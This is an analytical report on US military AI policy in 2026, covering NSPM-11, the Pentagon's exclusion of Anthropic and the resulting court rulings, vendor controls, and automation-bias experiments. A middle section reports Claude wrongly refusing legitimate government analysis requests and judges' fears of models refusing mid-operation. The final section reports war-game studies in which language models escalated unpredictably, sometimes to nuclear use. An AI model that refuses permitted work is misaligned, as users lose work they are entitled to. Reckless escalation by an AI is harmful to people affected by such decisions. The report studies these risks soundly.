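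Lawyers and campaigners expected significant changes. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The privacy group EPIC was more critical of the memorandum itself in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Both published within a week of the signing, before anyone could know what the Pentagon would write. The update could also tighten the rules, for example by covering AI agents, as Just Security recommends.

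Some of the new rules will probably stay secret. NSPM-11 calls for a classified annex and a separate policy on AI in national security systems, both also due within 90 days. It gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to propose standard methods for testing AI. For language models, those methods could matter more than the directive, because they are not limited to weapons.

### What remains of the 2024 limits

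President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. NSPM-11 rescinded it "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum, though NSPM-11 does not name the framework. The framework listed uses of AI that it prohibited or allowed only under conditions. Several of these uses involved the steps between intelligence and an attack, which Directive 3000.09 barely addresses.

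| Limit in the 2024 framework | What remains after NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| No intelligence report based solely on AI output without a warning to readers | No direct replacement found in public; general rules on describing sources remain |
| No AI estimates of civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff | No direct replacement found in public; the law of war and the targeting procedures still apply |
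| No removal of the human from decisions on using nuclear weapons | A 2022 policy and a provision in the 2025 defence act cover similar ground |
| No tracking of people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | The Constitution still applies, and NSPM-11 bars unlawful surveillance |

The warning on intelligence reports would have been especially relevant to the report on the Chinese ship. That report circulated in the spring of 2026, when the framework was formally still in force, and as far as is known it carried no warning. The analyst may not have known about the rule, or may have thought it did not apply because the chatbot had drawn on real intercepts. A rule like this needs practical support, such as a report template that the analyst can't close without filling in a line about AI.

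The limit on casualty estimates had a clearer purpose, because an AI program that counts people in drone footage may miss those indoors, and a commander who sees "0 civilians" on a screen may not ask how the program got that number. The framework allowed such programs but required tests of how often they were wrong and a trained person who was responsible for the number. Military staff may well continue both practices under other procedures, but the President no longer requires them in these terms.

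### AI that starts an action

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 goes further than the directive in describing how the military expects to use AI. Bloomberg reported that the passage on AI initiating actions under human monitoring is in a new chapter on the future of targeting. According to the doctrine, the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

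Doctrine sets out how staff should work, but it does not approve weapons or cancel the directive. If AI initiated an attack while an officer only watched, the weapon would be operator-supervised and would need the senior review unless an exemption or waiver applied. But "actions" could also mean smaller steps, such as an AI agent sending a camera drone to look at the truck, opening an electronic folder on it or nominating it for attack. The directive requires no senior review for these steps, even though they could determine which truck an officer considers.

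According to Bloomberg, the doctrine recognises that relying only on AI raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it doesn't provide those guidelines. It makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever tools they use. An appendix warns that automation does not replace human thinking.

One passage suggests that AI could quickly compare data from several sources to check whether information is true. This could help when the sources are independent. For example, a program might flag that a truck in a satellite image is too short to be a launcher, although two written reports call it one. Comparing two reports based on the same intercept would not help, unless the program had a record of where each came from.

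The Pentagon's assurance that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" is consistent with the doctrine, which presents AI-initiated action as something for the future. But it goes further than the published directive, which sets no such rule. Even if the assurance accurately describes current practice, that practice could change without anyone breaking a written requirement. The Pentagon could make the assurance binding by including a version of it in the updated directive and listing the decisions it covers.

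### What Congress has added

Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Lawmakers have mostly asked for information, requiring notice of changes to the directive and regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These reports could answer some of Human Rights Watch's questions if Congress published them.

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the 2027 defence act on 4 June 2026, the day before Trump signed NSPM-11, as Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported. Section 917 of the Senate committee's version would create a U.S. Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget, specialist careers and authority to run operational tests. The section is only in the Senate version, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance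 Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

The Pentagon is already preparing something similar. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. An internal memo of 30 November, described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), sets deadlines of 7 January for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for beginning initial operations. The memo says the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Vincent's account lists several other deadlines but none for the overdue directive.

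A new command could affect how autonomous weapons are tested, though it would not by itself change what a human has to decide before an attack. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office is separate from the services that buy weapons, oversees the standards for testing these weapons in realistic conditions. If a command whose main job is to field drones quickly also ran their operational tests, it might be tempted to pass a drone that was behind schedule and just short of the standards. Section 917 need not have this effect if the director keeps the power to set the standards and examine the results.

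Late in the year, Congress had not yet decided whether the section would become law. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the committee, expected Congress to settle the defence act and the defence spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Defense Daily's *Senate Appropriators’ $1.07 Trillion Defense Bill Shifts $69 Billion From Reconciliation Request* reported that lawmakers had not yet written the final versions as a funding deadline of 11 December approached.

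### Human control of nuclear weapons

US policy on nuclear weapons is much plainer. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The 2024 framework repeated this promise, but NSPM-11 rescinded the framework, so the promise now depends on the Posture Review, which a later administration can replace.

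The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". This statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition with penalties, but a president cannot withdraw it by memorandum.

The law refers to executing a decision, while the Posture Review also covers informing one. Informing matters more for threat identification, because someone would have to judge whether an attack was under way before a president could decide whether to launch. An AI summary that wrongly reported an attack could do enormous harm even if people carried out every later step.

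This kind of error has already happened without AI. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and called off the alert. They could do this because they had quick access to the original evidence. Neither the 2022 policy nor the 2025 law explicitly requires future warning systems that use AI to keep that access.

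## Limits that vendors place on military use

Pentagon policy contains little about language models that help choose targets, but the companies that make the models can set their own limits. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two of its limits, and the Pentagon excluded it from military work. Public documents from the lawsuits that followed describe how much control a vendor keeps after it hands a model to the military.

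### What a vendor can control on a classified network

A vendor can restrict use through its contract, train the model to refuse some requests, run a filter around the model, or keep control of updates and support staff. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how each method worked at Anthropic. Much of her account comes from sworn statements by Anthropic's managers, which the government did not rebut.

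Contract terms are easier to write than other limits, but harder to enforce. Anthropic's policy for Claude Gov, the version of Claude that the Pentagon has used since March 2025, was looser than its public one. By January 2026 it allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. It prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing these terms and cannot see what Pentagon staff type. If an officer broke them, the company would probably hear about it from a partner firm or a newspaper, and could then only complain, sue or stop selling.

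Trained refusals are part of the model file, so they still work on a closed network. For example, Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But a model responds only to the text it is given. The request "Rank these ten vehicles by how likely they are to be missile launchers" is the same whether an officer will check the list or a program will send a drone at the top entry. Training is therefore a poor way to enforce a rule about autonomous weapons, and it may also make the model refuse legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones.

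Filters on the public version of Claude can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. The filter on Claude Gov only gives each prompt a risk score. It cannot block anything, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic cannot read the scores. OpenAI says it controls its own filters on classified networks. If so, it could stop some requests that Anthropic could not. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later reached the press. He was criticising a rival on the day it announced its Pentagon deal, and no public test shows how well OpenAI's filters work.

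Control of updates gives a vendor limited power. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model, which doesn't change on its own. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving. Anthropic could stop supplying new models, but the old one would keep running. OpenAI's engineers have a better chance of noticing misuse, because they can work beside military users.

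### What "lawful" adds and leaves out

The Pentagon wanted Claude available "for all lawful uses". Under such terms, the vendor gives up its own restrictions, and government lawyers decide what the military may do with the model.

On surveillance, Amodei objected that AI makes things possible "that existing law was not written to address". US agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant, and lawyers disagree about whether this is legal. If an agency bought the records of ten million phones, a team of analysts could follow perhaps a hundred of the owners, but a language model with the right tools could write a profile of every owner. A lawful-use clause would permit the profiling if the lawyers approved the purchase, while Anthropic's terms would forbid it.

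The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to take precautions, but it does not expressly require a person to approve each strike. A lawful-use clause therefore does not prevent a drone from selecting its own targets when the current version of the Pentagon's directive allows it.

OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" at the end of February 2026 but added some limits. Under the wording it published, the Pentagon may not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This adds little to the directive, which does not require a human decision for each target. OpenAI has also said that the agreement refers to the rules in force when it was signed, so the contract's limits would stay the same if the directive were later relaxed. That could be the most useful part of the clause,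 because an update to the directive is overdue.

Days later OpenAI added a promise that the Pentagon would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. That wording does not cover unintended surveillance, and one of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

Vendors' published policies for ordinary customers are a poor guide to their military terms. OpenAI's general policy of October 2025 bans "weapons development, procurement, or use", all of which the Pentagon does. xAI's public policy has singled out weapons of mass destruction. In February 2025, Google dropped its ban on weapons work and its pledge against surveillance that violates international norms. The contracts setting out what Google and xAI accepted for classified work are not public. Hegseth told Anthropic in February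 2026 that the Pentagon's other vendors "have never raised" the company's concerns.

Even Anthropic's terms, the strictest publicly known, hardly affect threat identification. Claude may search the reports, describe the truck as a launcher and put it at the top of a list, as long as a person then decides whether to attack. Those terms would not have prevented the false report about the Chinese ship.

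The terms are also vague about weapons that humans play only a small role in controlling. Judges say the limit covers "lethal autonomous warfare", while the press usually writes "fully autonomous weapons". A swarm of drones that selects its own targets while an officer watches is autonomous under US policy, but a lawyer could argue that it is not "fully" autonomous.

### From negotiation to designation

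For about two years the Pentagon seemed content with Anthropic's limits. Its security agency gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of checks, and Anthropic received one of the Pentagon's AI awards in July 2025. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction. Anthropic agreed to remove all but two.

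Emil Michael negotiated with Amodei by email from December to early March. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael later described it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He had a point about the practical problem, since a ship's crew with 50 seconds to stop a missile wouldn't have time to call the company first.

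In January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, reportedly using Claude. The appeals judges mention only a sensitive overseas operation, but press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identify it as Maduro's capture, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). How the forces used Claude is not publicly known.

Accounts of the quarrel that followed also differ. The D.C. Circuit describes a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in the operation. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) goes further, summarising the government's evidence as showing that Anthropic had asserted a breach of its terms. Judge Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a company that supplies software to the Pentagon,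 and the record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Michael named nothing that Anthropic did to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection to Claude's use in it. Michael himself wrote that the contract "clearly permitted" the use, so by the end both sides agreed about the contract, and the remaining grievance was that someone at Anthropic had asked about the use.

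Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military contracts, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin observed that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential.

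Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would bar contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

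The formal reasoning came afterwards. Michael signed a four-page memo on 2 March, and Hegseth made the determination under two different laws on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here." Two more weeks of drafting might have produced a deal, but by then Anthropic had received the official letter, and on 9 March it sued in two courts.

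### Why two courts disagreed

Congress wrote the two laws for similar purposes but in different words.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, "or otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" it |
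| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Section 3252 dates from 2010, when Congress was worried about attacks on military computer systems. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon attributed the danger to "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin ruled that the law does not cover a company that openly negotiates over its contract. She also found that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

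The appeals court had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in a passage quoted by RedState. But he read the 2018 act as covering what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's reasons. In his reading, Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse some tasks, because training changes how Claude works. The Pentagon did not need to predict this manipulation, he reasoned, because Anthropic had openly said that it trains Claude this way.

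Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Lawyers often read lists this way. For example, a sign that bans "knives, guns or other objects" from a courtroom does not ban pens. Since the act's list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, Henderson thought the act covers only hostile or deceptive manipulation.

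The majority's strongest evidence is that Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other. This difference shows that a supplier need not be an enemy under the first law. It doesn't settle whether openly building a safety limit counts as manipulation, since "any person" describes only who acts.

A broad reading could cover ordinary business practices. According to the National Law Review article, a software company that cuts off customers who don't pay could "deny" the government a service. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) raises the question of a transport contractor that won't send its employees into a war zone without protection. The Pentagon probably won't designate every such company, but the ruling leaves the choice largely to the defense secretary.

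The judges also drew different conclusions about motive. Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February supports the appeals court's finding that the Pentagon acted because of a contract term, since Anthropic could apparently have avoided the designation by signing. But when Hegseth announced the designation, he accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. A dispute over military contracts also does not explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude.

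The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the cases differ in scope. Lin examined the President's ban covering all federal agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors, and one of the designations. The appeals court reviewed a narrower exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain. Its ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work, but doesn't restore the government-wide ban. According to Steptoe, as late as October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the decision broadly.

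The two courts also gave different weight to urgency. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the needs of a war in progress. In September the appeals court held that it was enough to let Anthropic respond after the decision. Lin thought an earlier hearing would have corrected a basic technical mistake. Michael had warned of "backdoors" through which Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, but by the summer the government no longer claimed that the company could do this.

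Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question, Foretek (2026) reported for the legal news service Law360. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026) writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that this one will probably succeed, since the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. By early December the court did not appear to have decided.

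### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's supporters base their case on democratic accountability, arguing that voters can remove a president who misuses AI but not Dario Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals case, said in an AFPI statement that a company should not become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The appeals court agreed that the President and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

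This argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor, and nobody in the case disputed its right to do so. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. Amodei said that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. The argument was stronger early in 2026, when Claude was the only commercial model on classified networks and Anthropic's conditions were hard to avoid. One vendor's conditions matter much less now that the Pentagon has agreements with eight companies.

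Accountability also doesn't explain why the Pentagon had to treat Anthropic as a security risk instead of ending its contracts. The law requires the secretary to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record showing which alternatives the Pentagon had considered. According to National Law Review, the appeals judges accepted the Pentagon's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. They also thought ending the contracts for the same stated reasons would have harmed Anthropic's reputation just as much.

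Congress, which is also part of the elected government, has not decided whether software may choose human targets without a person's approval. Meanwhile, officials and companies have been settling the question in contracts that the public mostly can't read.

Officials have sometimes overstated what Anthropic forbids. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) excerpts a 20 November CNBC interview in which Michael said that under Anthropic's terms "you can't use it for weapons development" or for managing a battlefield. The first claim conflicts with RedState's account of the appeals ruling, which lists weapons development among the uses Anthropic allowed. Michael may have been thinking of an earlier version of the terms, before Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, he replied "Not for sort of war activities", which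 does not rule out other uses.

### Whether Claude might refuse during an operation

The government's more practical worry is that a model might fail when lives depend on it. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" and making military operations fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

Claude has refused government requests, including some that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence, according to *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an account of the ruling by the conservative site PJ Media. An analyst who studies a missile unit works with all three. A model that has learned to avoid violent content may well refuse to analyze an intercept in which someone plans an attack, even though the analyst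 is trying to prevent the attack.

Anthropic developed Claude Gov partly to solve the problem of models refusing requests. The best-documented refusals happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the issue. There is no public record of Claude Gov refusing a request during a military operation. Anthropic says its government customers praised the model's performance.

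Even rare refusals could matter when people use a model heavily. Suppose a model wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, and staff send it 500 requests during an operation. The chance of at least one refusal is about 39 percent. An analyst who sees the refusal can rephrase the question, ask another model or open the reports, so the harm is probably small. If the model is one step in a chain of AI agents, the chain may stop without anyone knowing why. The danger that Katsas described is therefore greatest in the highly automated systems where Anthropic wanted a human to stay involved.

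The majority also feared that Anthropic would train its contract terms into future models, so that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. This is possible, since the company controls the training. But the Pentagon tests each new model before using it and can reject one that refuses too much. Testers would probably catch a broad refusal to discuss missile strikes, but they could easily miss a refusal that appears only with an unusual combination of words.

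Every vendor's model is hard to predict. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her remark supports both sides. If nobody can fully predict what Claude will do, a commander has reason to worry that it will refuse an order. For the same reason, a developer may think it unsafe to let Claude choose and attack targets alone, since wrongly attacking a crane lorry is at least as serious a failure as declining to look at it.

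Anthropic based its weapons limit on this unreliability. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A developer knows a good deal about how its model tends to fail, but Anthropic can't see classified use, so it can't know how often Claude fails on the Pentagon's tasks. The Pentagon has not published its own results. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance, by contrast, would still apply if Claude worked perfectly.

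### The effect on other vendors

If refusing a contract term can get a company designated a security risk, other developers may decide not to set any limits. Seventeen former national security officials made this argument on 20 October in a brief supporting Anthropic. They wrote that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk. Henderson similarly warned in her dissent that a contractor would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

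It is hard to show that the designation has already had this effect. Before imposing it, Hegseth said the other vendors had raised no such concerns, so they might have signed on the same terms anyway. OpenAI negotiated some limits in the same week and kept its contract. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared similar treatment, and more than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with doubts, but these reactions do not show that any vendor has dropped a safeguard.

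Anthropic's finances are also a poor guide to how smaller vendors would fare. The appeals court noted that the company's reported value had passed $900 billion after the exclusion, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public on 19 November. A company of that size can afford to lose the Pentagon as a customer and pay for two lawsuits. A small firm whose only product finds launchers in satellite pictures, and whose main customer is the military, would probably have to accept whatever terms it was offered.

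An Anthropic executive asked a partner company about an operation in Venezuela, and Michael later cited the question as evidence that Anthropic had become a threat. This may have a more immediate effect on vendors, who already learn very little about how the military uses their models. An engineer who suspects that staff are relying on a model for something it does badly, such as telling a launcher from a crane lorry, now has a reason to keep quiet.

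## What experiments show about human review of machine advice

Human approval guards against a machine's mistakes only if the human notices them. Psychologists were studying how often people notice such mistakes long before language models existed. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. An officer shows the first kind by approving an attack on a crane lorry because software labelled it a launcher, and the second by never looking at a real launcher because the software raised no alarm. People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

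### The reviewer's catch rate

A rough formula shows how much depends on the reviewer:

errors passed = nominations × machine error rate × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer spots. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 5 percent of them, or 50, are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of the errors approves 10 wrong targets, and one who catches 40 percent approves 30. These numbers are illustrative, because the Pentagon has published neither an error rate nor a catch rate for the Maven Smart System.

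Time pressure lowers the catch rate because reading takes time. Suppose 20 reviewers share the 1,000 nominations, and reading the reports behind each one takes ten minutes. They would need more than eight hours to check them all. If they have only two hours, they can check 240 nominations properly and glance at the summaries of the other 760. If a proper check catches 90 percent of errors and a glance catches 30 percent, the overall catch rate is 44 percent and about 28 errors get through.

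A heavy workload has a similar effect even when there is time for a proper check. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarizes studies in aviation, medicine and the military, which indicate that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when their attention is stretched.

Extra reviewers help less when they all rely on the same data. Suppose 20 of the 50 errors arose because the search software left out a report, so nobody could spot them from the summary, and each reviewer catches 60 percent of the other 30. One reviewer would miss 32 errors, and two would miss about 25. Adding more reviewers could not bring the total below 20. If two reviewers searched the original reports separately, and each caught 60 percent of all 50 errors, together they would miss only eight.

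The machine's error rate can change too. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that a model can quickly get worse in conditions unlike its training data, and that such failures can be hard to detect. One of their examples is a targeting model that was trained on data from forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. A unit that moves from forest to desert may keep assuming the old error rate.

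The formula does not count launchers that never reached the list or correct nominations that a reviewer rejects. A strict reviewer who rejects 10 percent of the 950 correct nominations misses 95 real targets.

### Two experiments on identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task is in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

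In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from the algorithm, the estimated rate was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those who knew somewhat more, and 16 percent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that a little knowledge made people overconfident. Participants switched about three percentage points more often in harder rounds. After AI advice, people who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 percent of the time,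 compared with more than 25 percent for those who had got every one wrong.

These figures measure reliance on advice rather than error, since switching from a wrong answer to a right one also counts. The 23 percent also includes rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer, so the rate when the advice contradicted that answer was probably much higher. Participants also had reason to want help, since they got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, little better than a coin toss.

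*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

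This is encouraging, but a reviewer can also miss an error without switching answers, if their own first answer was wrong and the machine agreed with it. The study does not count these cases as automation bias, but a measure of how often targeting officers catch machine errors would have to include them. The cadets identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent. If each group's first answers in the real rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets given wrong advice would have ended with a wrong answer about 31 percent of the time. That includes the 23 percent who started wrong and the 8 percent who switched. The same calculation gives 66 percent for the civilians.

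That implies catch rates of roughly 69 and 34 percent. The true rates were probably lower, because the practice rounds had no time limit. On these rough figures, most of the cadets' advantage came from recognising aircraft better, and a smaller part came from resisting bad advice. An officer's skill at the task itself may therefore matter at least as much as their attitude to AI.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of all trials. Only about half of the trials offered correct advice, so the cadets kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten of those. It is unclear how much of this reflects algorithm aversion, because many of the cadets presumably had the right answer already. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. Ignoring the algorithm was also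 a sound strategy in this experiment, because advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice contains no information.

Real military software is presumably right much more often, which may make its mistakes harder to catch. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If an upgrade cuts the machine's error rate from 5 percent to 2 percent but the catch rate falls from 80 to 50 percent, ten errors per 1,000 recommendations still get through, the same as before.

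Both experiments may also overstate how well officers would review machine advice, because participants had to commit to their own answer before they saw the advice. An officer who opens a ranked list sees the software's answer first.

### The Patriot shootings and the *Vincennes*

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

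Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and units made it worse by relying on the automated settings by default. According to the British inquiry into the Tornado, the Patriot crew had only about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had focused on recognising threats, not spotting false alarms. The battery was also missing some of its communications equipment, so the crew decided to fire with almost no independent evidence and without the wider air picture that might have contradicted their screen.

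An older case shows the danger of trusting a machine too little. In July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. This slightly overstates what Aegis did. In the usual account, it recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, while crew members reported that the plane was descending and sending a military code. In either account, the passengers would probably have lived if the crew had relied more on the computer.

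Machine advice can reduce misidentification, and when the machine is much more accurate than the person, a reviewer who is reluctant to accept its advice does harm. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies 77 percent of vehicles correctly and the software identifies 95 percent. If the analyst always deferred to the software, errors would fall from 23 to 5 in every 100 vehicles. An analyst who overruled the software only when it was wrong would make even fewer errors.

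Horowitz and Kahn's data somewhat supports the idea that people can learn this. When the algorithm prompted participants who had done badly during practice to change their answers, the change led to the right answer about half the time among those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70 percent of the time among those who knew most.

### Advice written by a language model

The algorithm in both experiments gave a simple recommendation, friend or enemy, and in the easier rounds participants could check it against a picture. A language model instead gives an officer a paragraph of text, which is now a common form of machine advice in the US military. No public experiment appears to measure how often officers or intelligence analysts catch the errors in such a paragraph.

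The available evidence suggests that reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors when the advice comes from a language model. Fluent explanations make a model's advice seem more credible, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*. A paragraph also takes longer to check than a label, although a sceptical reader can start with any reports it mentions.

A fairly cheap experiment could settle much of this. Researchers could give two hundred analysts forty old reports and a model's summary of them that contains ten known errors. Five would be claims that no report supports, and five would be omissions, such as leaving out the report that calls the truck a crane lorry. The analysts would probably find more of the unsupported claims than of the omissions, but nobody without access to classified work seems to know how large the difference is.

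### Language models in simulated crises

Officers can ask a language model to suggest courses of action as well as to summarize information, so the quality of its suggestions matters too. Researchers have tested this mainly through war games.

Two studies from 2024 shaped the debate. Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and without a predictable pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues presented a crisis scenario between the United States and China to national security experts and to OpenAI models of the GPT-4 generation. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed. These models are now several generations old, but few later studies have compared models with experts in this way.

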